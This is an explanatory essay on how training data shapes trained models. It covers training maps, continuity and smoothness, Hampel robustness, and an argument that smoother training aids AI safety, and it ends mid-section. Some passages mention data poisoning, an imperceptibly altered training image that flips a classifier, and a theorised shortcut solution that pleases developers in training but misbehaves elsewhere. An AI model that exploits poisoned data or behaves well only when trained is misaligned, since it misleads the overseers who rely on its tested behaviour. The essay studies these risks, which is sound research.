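# How Smoothly Trained Models Depend on Their Training Data, and Why It Matters for Interpretability and Safety

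## Training as a function from data to a model

In machine learning, a programmer chooses the general form of a program, leaves some numbers in it open, and runs a procedure that sets those numbers from examples, instead of writing out the program's rules by hand. The finished program is a *model*, the numbers are its *parameters*, the examples form the *dataset*, and the procedure is *training*. The same procedure yields different models from different examples, so training is a mathematical function that takes a dataset and returns a model.

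How strongly a model depends on its data also matters in practice. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) lists unwanted behaviours that researchers have traced to training data, including memorisation of private records and vulnerabilities caused by a few poisoned examples. Predicting or correcting such behaviour through the data requires knowing how a change in the data affects the model.

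### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A straight line through the origin is one of the simplest models. It predicts θx for the input x, and its only parameter is the slope θ. Each training example is a pair (x, y), an input and its correct answer, or *label*. Training also needs a *loss*, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The usual loss for a line is the sum of the squared differences between the predictions and the labels. For the three examples (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), the loss is 14(θ − 1)², which is zero at θ = 1, where the line runs through all three points.

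Algebra gives a formula for that slope. Most larger models have no such formula, so developers train them with *gradient descent*. The gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. For the line, the gradient is 28(θ − 1). If we start at θ = 0 and subtract 0.01 times the gradient at each step, the slope goes to 0.28, then 0.48, and reaches 0.96 after ten steps. Any other starting slope would lead to the same answer, because this loss is shaped like a single bowl.

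Other losses have several low points, or *local minima*, and the result of training then depends on the starting parameters. *Propagating data noise through the fit* (2026) gives a toy case in which the model outputs θ² and the target is a positive number d, with loss ½(θ² − d)². The minima are at √d and −√d, and the starting value of θ determines which one gradient descent finds. Both minima give the same output in this case, but different minima can generally give different outputs.

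A *neural network* is a model made of layers of simple units, or *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights and constants are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. Its dataset is far too large to process in full at every step, so each step uses a *minibatch*, a small random sample of examples. This makes gradient descent noisier but much faster, as *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains. A training run involves random choices, chiefly the starting parameters and the order of the examples. *Seed* refers to all of these choices together,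 and a different seed generally gives a different model from the same data.

Developers train language models in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. *Fine-tuning* continues training from the pretrained parameters on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as questions with good answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of models with published training data, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens weighted towards skills such as mathematics and code, and then a stage for long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens for the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that turn such a model into an assistant, which is under one per cent of the pretraining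 figure.

### The training map

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, a paper on predicting the effects of data changes, set out a compact notation for all this. They start from a pool of n possible examples and describe a dataset by a list of *data weights* w = (w₁, …, wₙ), one number per example. Training multiplies the loss of example i by wᵢ. A weight of 1 keeps the example, a weight of 0 removes it, and a weight of 0.5 makes it count half. Three functions follow:

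- The *training map* A takes the data weights to the parameters of the trained model, A(w).
- A *measurement* φ takes a trained model to a single number, such as its loss on one test question.
- The *model output function* f = φ∘A does both in turn, so that f(w) = φ(A(w)) is the number one would read off after training on the dataset w.

For the line through the origin, A(w) = Σwᵢxᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢxᵢ². If φ is the squared error on the test point (4,4), then φ(θ) = (4θ − 4)², and substituting A(w) for θ gives f(w) = (4A(w) − 4)².

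For a neural network, A is a long sequence of steps. Step t starts from the current state sₜ (the parameters, plus any running averages the method keeps), multiplies the gradient of each example in the minibatch by that example's data weight, and uses the sum of these to compute the next state sₜ₊₁. The data weights therefore enter the computation repeatedly. Slightly changing a weight in the first step also shifts the parameters at which the second step computes its gradients, and so on to the end of the run, which may be many thousands of steps later.

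A plain list of examples is enough to identify a dataset, but it can only change in jumps. Weights allow datasets in between, so one can ask how fast the model changes as an example's weight decreases. To represent a replacement, we put both versions of the example in the pool and move the weight from the old one to the new. Weights also help because there are too many possible datasets to try. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that n examples already have 2ⁿ subsets. The direct way to learn f(w) for any one of them is *retraining*, which means running the whole procedure again, and nobody can do that for more than a tiny fraction of them. To estimate the rest, we would need to know how f behaves between the datasets that someone has tried.

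A includes everything other than the data weights, such as the network's architecture, the step size, and the seed if it is fixed. This choice of inputs can vary. Engstrom and colleagues use the same composition φ∘A with other inputs, such as the step size at each point in training. A study of fine-tuning can also treat the pretrained parameters as a fixed part of A and vary only the fine-tuning data, so that retraining takes far less compute. But the map from fine-tuning data to a model is a different function from the map from pretraining data to a model, and the first can be well-behaved even if the second is not.

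### Three ways to compare two models

We need a way to measure the distance between models before we can say that a small change in the data made a small change in the model. There are at least three candidate measures, and they can give very different results.

The most literal measure of how far apart two models are is the distance between their lists of parameters, but this distance can be large even when the models compute the same function. For example, a network with one input and two neurons computes 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(5x) if the first neuron has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 2, and the second has 5 and −3. Swapping the neurons, each with its own weights, leaves every output unchanged but moves the parameters by a distance of √82, or about 9. A layer of d neurons has d! such orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten neurons. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks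 via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) describes another symmetry of ReLU networks. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and its constant by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, also leaves the function unchanged, so two networks that compute the same function can have parameters arbitrarily far apart. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey many more such transformations, including some in the attention layers of language models.

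A small parameter change can also have a large effect on a model's behavior. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a single weight to zero in Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. Its score on a set of four-choice science questions fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, roughly what guessing would give. They took the weight's position from earlier work, which had located it by the extreme internal signals it produces. In five other models they zeroed the two largest weights and saw essentially no effect, so choosing weights by size alone does not find the ones that matter this much. One can therefore tell little about the effect of a parameter change from its size without knowing where in the network it falls.

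The second candidate compares the functions themselves. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, define the squared distance between two networks as the average, over inputs, of the squared difference between their outputs. They trained one image classifier from three random starts on 5,000 small photographs. The three runs' parameters began far apart and moved further apart, but their outputs began nearly the same, changed in nearly the same way early in training, and separated only later. They also tracked a network over successive passes through the data and found that, for most of training, larger changes in parameters went with smaller changes in outputs.

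Benjamin and colleagues estimated this distance to within a few per cent using only a few hundred inputs. The estimate depends on which inputs are used, since nobody can try them all. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, warn that two models may agree on a test set because its items are easy, but disagree on unfamiliar ones. They add that models can produce similar outputs through dissimilar internal activity, which matters to anyone trying to explain how a model works internally.

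The third candidate, which f expresses, is a comparison on one chosen behaviour. This is often what people care about, and it takes little compute, but a single number can leave out many differences between models. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between a language model and a compressed copy of it, which stores the parameters less precisely. The two had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Across all 145, the median share of questions that changed between right and wrong was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, the copy lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others. Singh cautions that equal gains and losses are more likely to occur by chance on such a short test, and the median is the better guide. Models that differ in more than compression diverge further.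 *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that pairs of leading models gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions in one large exam, and even those with the closest scores diverged substantially.

Closeness on average also doesn't guarantee closeness on any particular behaviour. Suppose two models agree on all but one in a million inputs. Their average distance is close to zero, but if φ measures only the answer to an input where they disagree, its values for the two models may differ as much as possible. A claim that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the trained model therefore has to specify how distance between models is measured. For example, if a change in the data made training return the same network with two neurons swapped, the parameters would change a lot but the behaviour would stay the same.

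### One changed label

The line through the origin doesn't have these complications. Its only parameter is its slope, and different slopes always give different functions. If two slopes differ by 0.1, their predictions at x differ by 0.1x. This makes the line a good example for studying how a change in data changes a model.

Even in this simple model, sensitivity depends on which change is made to the data. With all weights equal to 1, the slope is Σxy/Σx². For (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3) this is (1 + 4 + 9)/(1 + 4 + 9) = 1. If someone mistypes the last label as 6, the denominator stays at 14, the numerator rises to 1 + 4 + 18 = 23, and the slope becomes 23/14, or about 1.643. Raising the first label by the same amount, from 1 to 4, would move the slope by only 3/14, about 0.214, because an example with a larger x has more leverage. Removing any one of the three original points would not change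 the slope, since the other two lie on the same line.

A standard way to make the fit less sensitive is to add a penalty of 14θ² to the loss, which discourages large slopes. The best slope then becomes Σxy/(Σx² + 14).

| Labels | Slope, no penalty | Slope, penalty of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 6 | 1.643 | 0.821 |
| Shift | 0.643 | 0.321 |

The penalty halves the effect of the mistake, but it also halves the slope on the correct data, which the unpenalised line fit perfectly. The model now predicts 1.5 at x = 3, where the right answer is 3. The shift is still about 64% of the slope on the correct data in both columns. A heavier penalty shrinks both the slope and the shift, and in the limit the slope is zero whatever the labels are, which makes the procedure perfectly stable but useless.

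The same question is much harder to answer for a neural network, because its loss has many minima and there is no formula like Σxy/Σx² for the one training reaches. That minimum depends on the path training takes, so a small change in the data may shift the end point slightly or lead to a different minimum altogether.

A training map is smooth, roughly, if its response to a small change in the data is steady enough to extrapolate. The line with the heaviest penalty has a smooth training map, which raises the question of whether smoothness is worth having. A second question is how close the training of real networks can come to being smooth, and how much that would reduce the quality of the model.

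## Continuity, bounded sensitivity and smoothness

To say precisely that small changes in the data cause small changes in the model, we need a distance between datasets and a distance between models. Here d(D, D′) is the distance between datasets D and D′, and f is the model output function, which maps a dataset to one measured number. Continuity, bounded sensitivity and smoothness are increasingly strong conditions on f. Continuity and bounded sensitivity can also be defined for the training map A itself, using a distance between models instead of the difference between two values of f.

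### The definitions

The function f is *continuous* at D if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that

d(D, D′) < δ implies |f(D) − f(D′)| < ε.

Continuity doesn't limit how small δ has to be. The function f may be continuous even if a change of one millionth in the data moves the output by a hundred, as long as the effect shrinks to zero as the change does.

*Bounded sensitivity*, or Lipschitz continuity, requires one constant K that works for every pair of datasets:

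|f(D) − f(D′)| ≤ K · d(D, D′).

With K = 2, a change of 0.01 in the data moves the output by at most 0.02.

*Smoothness* limits how fast the rate of change itself can vary. It needs data that can change gradually, so the usual input is the list of data weights w. Let ∇f(w) be the list of rates at which f changes with each weight. Then f is *β-smooth* if

‖∇f(w) − ∇f(w′)‖ ≤ β‖w − w′‖.

It follows that a straight-line prediction from w has a limited error:

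|f(w′) − f(w) − ∇f(w)·(w′ − w)| ≤ (β/2)‖w′ − w‖².

Halving the change in the weights therefore cuts the largest possible error to a quarter.

Two small examples show that the three properties are different. Suppose training the earlier model, which outputs θ² and has the target d, finds the minimum at √d. This parameter is a continuous function of d, but no K bounds its sensitivity near d = 0. Raising d from 0 to 0.0001 moves the parameter by 0.01, which is a hundred times as much, and the ratio is even larger for smaller changes. The median of the numbers 0, 1 and x has bounded sensitivity, with K = 1, but it is not smooth. It stays at 0 while x is negative, equals x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 from then on, so its slope jumps at x = 0 and x = 1. Extrapolating from x = −0.1 would therefore lead someone to predict, wrongly, that raising x never changes the median.

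The slope of the line through the origin is a smooth function of the data weights. Suppose the examples are (1,1), (2,2) and the mistyped (3,6), and give the mistyped one the weight w. The fitted slope is (5 + 18w)/(5 + 9w), and it changes at the rate 45/(5 + 9w)². The straight-line prediction is that lowering w from 1 to 0.9 reduces the slope by 0.023, and the true reduction is 0.025. The prediction is much worse for complete removal, giving a slope of 1.41 when the correct value is 1. The rate of change rises from 0.23 at w = 1 to 1.8 at w = 0, and the smallest β valid for all w from 0 to 1 is 6.48. Smoothness guarantees that the straight-line prediction is accurate only for changes in weight that are small compared with 1/β.

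On a bounded set of datasets, such as those whose weights all lie between 0 and 1, smoothness implies bounded sensitivity, which implies continuity. If the set is unbounded, smoothness no longer guarantees bounded sensitivity. For example, the slope of x² changes at a constant rate but grows without limit.

"Stable" can refer to any of these conditions. In *Encoding of Data Sets and Algorithms*, Doctor, Mao and Mhaskar (2023) call an algorithm stable if its measured performance is a continuous function of the data distribution. In most of learning theory, stability instead means a bound on the effect of a single example.

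### Distances between datasets

The simplest distance between two datasets is the number of examples one has to replace to turn one into the other. Under this distance, every training procedure is continuous, even one that returns unrelated models for any two different datasets. Different datasets are always at least 1 apart, so if δ = ½, the only dataset within δ of D is D itself, and the output cannot differ. It is more informative to bound how much the output can change when one example is replaced, as the theory of algorithmic stability does.

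Data weights allow gradual change, but we still have to choose how to measure the total change in the weights. Removing 100 examples changes the weights by 100 if we add up the individual changes, and by 10 if we use Euclidean distance. A value of K is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

A change to the training data can also be measured by how far the examples move. Changing a label from 3 to 3.01 is then a shift of 0.01, whereas counting replaced examples treats it as a full replacement. Distance suits measurements and images better than text, where the smallest possible edit replaces one token with another.

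Finally, one can treat each dataset's examples as random draws from a probability distribution and compare the distributions. If we picture each distribution as a heap of sand with a total mass of 1, the *Kantorovich distance* is the smallest average distance the sand must move to turn one heap into the other. The *Prokhorov distance* is at most ε if one can do this by moving a fraction ε of the sand any distance and the rest by no more than ε. Both distances also apply to two finite datasets if each example in a dataset counts as an equal share of its mass.

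These distances can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Take a dataset of 1,000 zeros, and either move one value to 1,000 or move every value to 0.01:

| | One value moves to 1,000 | Every value moves to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples replaced | 1 | 1,000 |
| Kantorovich distance | 1 | 0.01 |
| Prokhorov distance | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Change in the mean | 1 | 0.01 |
| Change in the median | 0 | 0.01 |

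Moving the single value is a hundred times larger than the other change under the Kantorovich distance, but ten times smaller under the Prokhorov distance.

### Well-posed problems

The idea that an answer should depend continuously on the data is much older than machine learning. In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard called a problem *well-posed* if a solution exists, is unique, and changes continuously with the data. Predicting how heat will spread through a metal bar is well-posed, but working out the earlier temperatures from the final ones is not, because very different starting temperatures can lead to almost the same final ones.

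Learning from examples resembles the backward problem because it infers a rule from its observed results. Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2003), in *Statistical Learning*, note that choosing a function with the lowest training loss is in general ill-posed for any fixed number of examples. They trace the earliest relevant notion of stability to the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, who described it as continuity of the map from data to solution.

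Tikhonov's remedy, *regularisation*, adds a penalty that favours small solutions. Suppose a model with two parameters predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and its two training examples have nearly identical inputs, (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). If both labels are 1, the exact fit is θ = (1, 0), but changing the second label to 1.01 makes it (0, 1). A change of 0.01 in one label therefore moves the parameters by 1.41. Adding a penalty of 0.1(θ₁² + θ₂²) to the sum of squared errors reduces this movement to about 0.0035, while the predictions for the original labels fall only from 1 to about 0.97 and 0.98. The penalty changes the predictions so little because the unstable direction, raising one parameter while lowering the other, hardly affects them.

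Even without the penalty, this problem meets Hadamard's conditions, because its solution exists, is unique, and is continuous in the labels. But its sensitivity is about 141, and numerical analysts call a problem this sensitive *ill-conditioned*. The problem becomes ill-posed only when the two inputs are identical, because any θ₁ and θ₂ with the right sum then fit equally well.

### Hampel's qualitative robustness

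Statisticians came to continuity through a different concern, that real data rarely come from exactly the distribution their methods assume. *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971) makes this concern precise. Let Tₙ be an estimate computed from n random draws, so that Tₙ is itself random and has its own distribution. The method is *qualitatively robust* at the source P if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, whenever another source Q is within Prokhorov distance δ of P, the distributions of Tₙ under P and under Q are within ε of each other for every n.

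The Prokhorov distance suits this purpose because it stays small even when many observations contain small errors and a small fraction contain large ones (Hable and Christmann, 2009, *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines*). Rounding is an example of a small error, and a misplaced decimal point is an example of a large one.

The mean fails Hampel's test. *Domains of weak continuity of statistical functionals* (Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle, 2015) shows why with a dataset of n numbers, one equal to n and the rest 0. As n grows, the Prokhorov distance between this dataset and one of all zeros shrinks as 1/n, but the mean stays at 1, while the median stays at 0. More generally, *Note on Qualitative Robustness of Multivariate Sample Mean and Median* (Gordienko, Novikov and Ruiz de Chávez, 2013) reports that the sample mean is not qualitatively robust at any distribution, while the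 median is robust wherever it is unique. If half the mass is at 0 and half at 1, the median isn't unique, and an arbitrarily small shift of mass can move it from one value to the other.

For any fixed n, the mean is a continuous function of the n numbers. *A definition of qualitative robustness for general point estimators, and examples* (2014) distinguishes *finite-sample* robustness, where δ may depend on n, from the full property, where one δ must work for all n. The mean has finite-sample robustness but not the full property, because the δ it needs keeps shrinking as the dataset grows.

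Whether a statistic counts as robust also depends on how one measures distance. Ellis (2013) points out in *Singularity of Data Analytic Operations* that both the mean and the median have bounded sensitivity when one measures how far the data points move. Gordienko and colleagues construct a distance under which the mean passes a modified version of Hampel's test and the median fails, the reverse of the usual result. They stress that they did not choose this distance for its usefulness in statistics. Restricting the allowed changes can also make the mean robust. Krätschmer and colleagues prove that it is robust if both sources must be exponential distributions, a standard model of waiting times, which excludes the rare but enormous outliers in their example.

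Hampel proved that a method is robust if its result is a continuous function of the source distribution. Hable and Christmann took this approach with support vector machines, which fit a function by minimising the average loss plus a penalty λ on the function's size. They proved that, for a fixed λ, the fitted function exists, is unique and depends continuously on the data, so the problem is well-posed in Hadamard's sense. They assumed a convex loss with a bounded slope and a bounded, continuous measure of similarity between inputs, so the proof doesn't cover squared error, whose slope grows without limit.

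The result is "qualitative" because it gives no explicit relation between ε and δ, as *Statistical Robustness of Empirical Risks in Machine Learning* (2020) explains. A numerical guarantee requires stronger assumptions. In *Statistical Robustness of Kernel Learning Estimator with Respect to Data Perturbation*, Zhang, Xu and Sun (2024) prove qualitative robustness for a broad class of convex losses, including some with corners. They prove bounded sensitivity, meaning a bound proportional to the Kantorovich distance between the sources, only for losses without corners and under further conditions.

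### Tasks that force a jump

Some tasks have no continuous solution. Ellis gives the example of a college that admits or rejects applicants based on two scores. It must accept the best possible pair of scores and reject the worst, and the scores can vary gradually between these extremes, so the decision must flip somewhere in between. Similarly, a measurement φ that records only whether a model answers a question correctly can change only by jumping, even if the probability of the correct answer changes gradually with the data. Replacing φ with that probability removes this particular jump without changing the model.

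Every sensible method of fitting a line to points in the plane is discontinuous at some dataset. Ellis shows this with a family of three-point datasets that fills a triangle. On the triangle's edge, the three points always lie exactly on one line, which any sensible method must return. One trip round the edge turns this line through 180 degrees, back to where it began. If the method were continuous across the whole triangle, this half turn could be shrunk gradually to no turn at all, which is impossible. For the line through the origin with slope Σxy/Σx², the discontinuity occurs when every x is zero and the slope is undefined.

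Datasets near such points seem to be rare. Ellis guesses that they cause trouble less than 1% of the time, but shows two real datasets where moving a few observations by 1/20,000 of the data's spread shifts the fitted line disproportionately. In one, the shift is probably still too small to matter in practice. Ellis has not analysed the training of neural networks, though he suggests the same methods might apply to it.

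### A loss with two minima

A model with a single parameter is enough to show how the training procedure affects continuity. Let example i be a number zᵢ, with loss θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 − zᵢθ. The average loss over the dataset is

L(θ) = θ⁴/4 − θ²/2 − bθ,

where b is the mean of the zᵢ, so the data affect training only through b. For b between about −0.385 and 0.385, this loss has two minima with a hill between them. At b = 0 the minima lie at −1 and +1 and are equally deep. A slightly positive b makes the right-hand one deeper, and a slightly negative b the left-hand one. A procedure that always returned the deepest minimum would therefore jump from about −1 to about +1 as b crossed zero.

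Gradient descent behaves differently. With step size η, each step computes

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η(θₖ³ − θₖ − b).

This is a polynomial in θₖ and b, so after any fixed number of steps the result is a polynomial in b, which is continuous and smooth. Its sensitivity can still be very large. Start at θ = 0 and let sₖ be the rate at which θₖ changes with b, at b = 0. There the parameter stays at 0, on top of the hill, and differentiating the update gives sₖ₊₁ = (1 + η)sₖ + η. Since s₀ = 0, after t steps

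sₜ = (1 + η)ᵗ − 1.

For η = 0.1 this is about 116 after 50 steps and 13,780 after 100. As training continues, the graph of the final parameter against b gets steeper at zero and approaches the jump. Away from zero, the extra steps make the result less sensitive. At b = 0.1, for instance, the run settles into the right-hand minimum and the sensitivity falls towards 0.44.

A different starting point removes the problem near b = 0 altogether:

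| | Deepest minimum | 50 steps from θ = 0 | 50 steps from θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = −0.01 | −1.005 | −0.78 | 0.995 |
| b = 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.78 | 1.005 |
| Change | 2.01 | 1.57 | 0.01 |

The run from 0.5 goes to the right-hand minimum for every b above −0.375. It is far more stable than a procedure that finds the deepest minimum, but it returns the worse solution when b is between −0.375 and 0, because the left-hand minimum is deeper there.

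Similar reasoning applies to larger models. If every operation in a training run is smooth, a finite sequence of them is also smooth and has bounded sensitivity over weights between 0 and 1. However, the bound may be too large to be useful in practice. If each of 10,000 steps increased differences by 1%, they would grow by a factor of about 10⁴³ in total. The sizes of K and β therefore matter, and researchers have developed measures such as metasmoothness to estimate regularity from actual training runs.

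Real training also includes operations that are not smooth. The slope of ReLU jumps at zero, so a gradient step in a ReLU network can jump too. Jumps also come from threshold rules, such as a filter that drops every document below a set quality score, and from keeping whichever saved copy of the model did best on a test. Human decisions can have the same effect. Ellis counts an analyst's judgement, made after seeing the data, about how to proceed as part of the map from data to result.

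### One seed or the distribution over seeds

The two starting points in the example correspond to two seeds. When the seed is fixed, A maps each dataset to one model. If the seed is random, each dataset instead gives a probability distribution over models, and we can ask whether this distribution changes continuously with the data.

It can do so even when individual runs jump. Suppose the starting value of θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and each run continues until it settles. For small b the top of the hill lies at about −b, and runs that start to the right of it end on the right. Raising b from −0.01 to 0.01 therefore increases the share of runs that end on the right from 49.5% to 50.5%. The distribution over models has barely changed, but the 1% of seeds that start between −0.01 and 0.01 now give a completely different model.

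Conversely, if every seed gives a map from data to model with sensitivity at most K, then the distribution over models moves by at most K times the change in the data, measured in Kantorovich distance. This follows from pairing the runs that share a seed. Continuity of the distribution is enough to support a claim about what a dataset tends to produce, but predicting how a data change will affect one particular model requires continuity for that model's seed.

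### Properties with similar names

Research on *adversarial robustness* concerns whether a small change to a model's input, such as a few altered pixels, can change its output while the model and its training data stay fixed. A line fitted to labels equal to 1,000x is very steep in its input, but moving the label at x = 3 by one unit shifts its slope by 3/14, exactly as it would for a line of slope 1. A model can also ignore its input completely and still be sensitive to its training data. If a training procedure returns "always yes" or "always no" according to the majority of its training labels, changing one label in a close vote can change which model it returns.

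In optimisation, "β-smooth" usually describes the loss as a function of the parameters, with the data held fixed. The inequality is the same as the one above, with θ in place of w and the loss in place of f. This smoothness helps gradient descent make steady progress, but it doesn't prevent jumps in the trained model. The loss with two minima is a polynomial, so it is β-smooth on any bounded interval, yet the location of its deepest minimum still jumps.

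Work on *distribution shift* studies how well a trained model performs on test data from a different source, for example when a hospital uses a diagnostic model trained on another hospital's scans. The model stays fixed while the test data change. A training procedure that always returned the same poor diagnostic model would have zero sensitivity to its training data, but the model would do badly at both hospitals.

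## The argument that a smooth training map makes models safer

The case for a smooth training map has four premises:

1. Developers control how models behave largely through the training data.
2. Foreseeing the effect of a data change without retraining requires the model to respond to such changes in a regular way.
3. Safety tests on one model are evidence about its retrained successor only if the two behave alike in the respects that matter.
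4. Bounded sensitivity limits the harm that a few mistaken or malicious examples can do.

If all four are true, smoother training would help developers choose safe data, reuse the results of safety tests and contain bad examples. Only choosing data needs smoothness in the strict sense, because it involves extrapolating from a rate of change. Bounded sensitivity with a small enough constant would be enough for the other two.

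### Data as the means of control

*Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that most current alignment methods work by changing the data a model learns from. Some fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. Others collect people's preferences between answers and reward the model for producing the kind people prefer.

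In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) describes alignment methods as ordinary training methods with different data. For example, instruction tuning uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but on demonstrations of helpful behaviour. Hoogland also argues that data matters more than architecture, because different architectures trained on the same data often form very similar internal representations, while training one architecture on two very different datasets produces completely different models.

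The premise allows for means of control other than data, such as choosing the architecture and the step size or putting safeguards around a finished model. Reinforcement learning is a more serious complication, because the model's own actions produce much of the data it learns from, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge. A small change in what the developer supplies can alter the model's early actions, which alter the later data, and so on. One can still define a training map from the developer's tasks and rewards to the final model, but this feedback gives small differences another way to grow.

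### Foreseeing the effect of a change

If training is smooth, a developer can predict the effect of small changes to the data weights by extrapolating in a straight line. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that without smoothness, no simple formula is likely to predict the effect of a data change. They add that many standard training routines are not smooth, but that slight modifications can often make them so. Using smooth routines with the seed fixed, they predicted the effect of removing a random 1% of the data. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the true losses for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model. Someone who chose which examples to remove for their effect, rather than at random, could cause much larger changes.

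Continuity alone is not enough for prediction. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with the logistic map, a rule that biologists use to model the size of a population from one generation to the next:

xₙ₊₁ = r·xₙ(1 − xₙ).

With r = 4, a start of 0.51 gives 0.530 after ten steps, but a start of 0.52 gives 0.996. The result after ten steps is a polynomial in the starting value, so it is smooth, and its sensitivity is bounded by 4¹⁰, or about a million. As the start moves from 0.51 to 0.52, the result falls to 0 and climbs back to 1 three times. The slope at 0.51 is about 1,022, so a straight-line prediction for 0.52 gives 10.8, even though the rule never produces a value above 1. For a start of 0.5101, the straight line gives 0.633 and the true result is 0.631. Extrapolation therefore works only over changes too small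 to be of much use.

Stein and Raidl use the example to explain *learning opacity*, their term for how little researchers understand about how networks learn. Weather forecasters face a similar problem because they cannot measure the atmosphere exactly and their errors grow. Machine learning researchers, by contrast, have the code, the data and every starting parameter, and they can run the whole process and watch it. Stein and Raidl say these researchers lack *pragmatic understanding*, the ability to anticipate the characteristic results of a system's rules without exact calculation, and to intervene successfully.

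Some of Stein and Raidl's evidence concerns starting parameters, which researchers pick at random from a probability distribution. In one experiment, a change to a single setting of that distribution determined whether training converged. In another, the choice of distribution shifted the test error by up to 12%. Stein and Raidl concede that whether such a change counts as small is a matter of judgement. For training data, they cite experiments in which the order of the examples affected both the speed of learning and the quality of the model. They also cite a case in which an invisible alteration to one training photograph flipped a classifier's answers on 16 of 30 test photographs.

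That last case comes from Koh and Liang (2017), *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, and it is weaker evidence of erratic training than it first appears. Koh and Liang trained only the top layer of an existing image network to tell dogs from fish, which amounts to logistic regression, a model whose loss is shaped like a single bowl. The alteration moved the photograph's pixels by less than 1% of the typical distance between a training image and the average of its class. But in the features that the fixed layers passed to the top layer, the change was about as large as the corresponding typical distance between features. Much of the amplification therefore happened before the trained layer. Someone examining the features might have noticed the change, though a person looking at the photograph couldn't have foreseen the result.

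Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible. A network that didn't respond to its training data could not learn different things from different data, so removing this sensitivity would fundamentally change how such systems learn. But a sensitive result can still be predictable. The function f(w) = 1000w is very sensitive to w and easy to extrapolate, whereas extrapolation fails for the logistic map because its slope changes so quickly. Training could in principle keep the sensitivity that learning needs and still be smooth enough to forecast.

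Forecasts like those of Ilyas and Engstrom come from a long calculation through the entire training run. Pragmatic understanding means predicting without such a calculation, so these forecasts don't refute Stein and Raidl. A calculated forecast may still be enough for the safety argument, because a developer who knows that a batch of documents will make a model more dangerous can leave the batch out without understanding why it has that effect.

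Some useful forecasts don't require every parameter to behave regularly. Ecologists can predict the sizes of predator and prey populations without following individual animals, and Stein and Raidl suggest looking for a similarly coarse description of training. Scaling laws already provide one by relating a model's loss to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Hoogland notes that these laws are much less informative about when any particular ability will appear. The second premise is therefore more defensible if it requires regularity only in the quantity being predicted.

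### Thresholds in behaviour

The loss may be the wrong quantity to predict, because a model's behaviour can change completely while its loss changes only slightly. *Singular learning theory*, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, shows how this can happen. It mostly concerns an idealised Bayesian learner, which uses the data to assign a probability to every possible setting of the parameters, instead of following gradient descent to one setting.

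Suppose this learner has two candidate solutions. One is simple and slightly inaccurate, and the other is complex and more accurate. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a formula for the odds between them, which, leaving out minor terms, is

ln(P(simple) / P(complex)) ≈ c·ln n − a·n.

Here n is the number of training examples, a is the extra average loss of the simple solution, and c is the difference in complexity. The theory measures complexity by how quickly the loss rises around a solution, so that broad, flat regions count as simple. If a = 0.01 and c = 10, the formula gives these probabilities:

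| Training examples | Probability of the simple solution |
|---|---|
| 8,500 | 99.6% |
| 9,118 | 50% |
| 9,500 | 3% |

About 12% more data from the same source takes the learner from near-certainty about one solution to near-certainty about the other. The two solutions differ in average loss by only 0.01, so someone watching the loss would see almost no change. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the simple solution might be a shortcut that satisfies the developer on most training inputs and misbehaves elsewhere. They cite experiments in which small transformers, the type of network behind language models, first approached a simple, general solution and later settled on one that memorised their training tasks. This resembles the theory's prediction, with training steps in place of examples, but gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, and the formula can't be expected to locate the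 threshold for a large model.

A developer therefore has to establish regularity for the behaviour of interest, because a smooth loss does not guarantee it. In the example, the probability of the simple solution is a continuous function of the amount of data, but it changes so sharply near 9,118 examples that continuity offers little protection. The formula does give the threshold in advance, so someone with the right theory can predict even an abrupt change.

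### Reusing the results of safety tests

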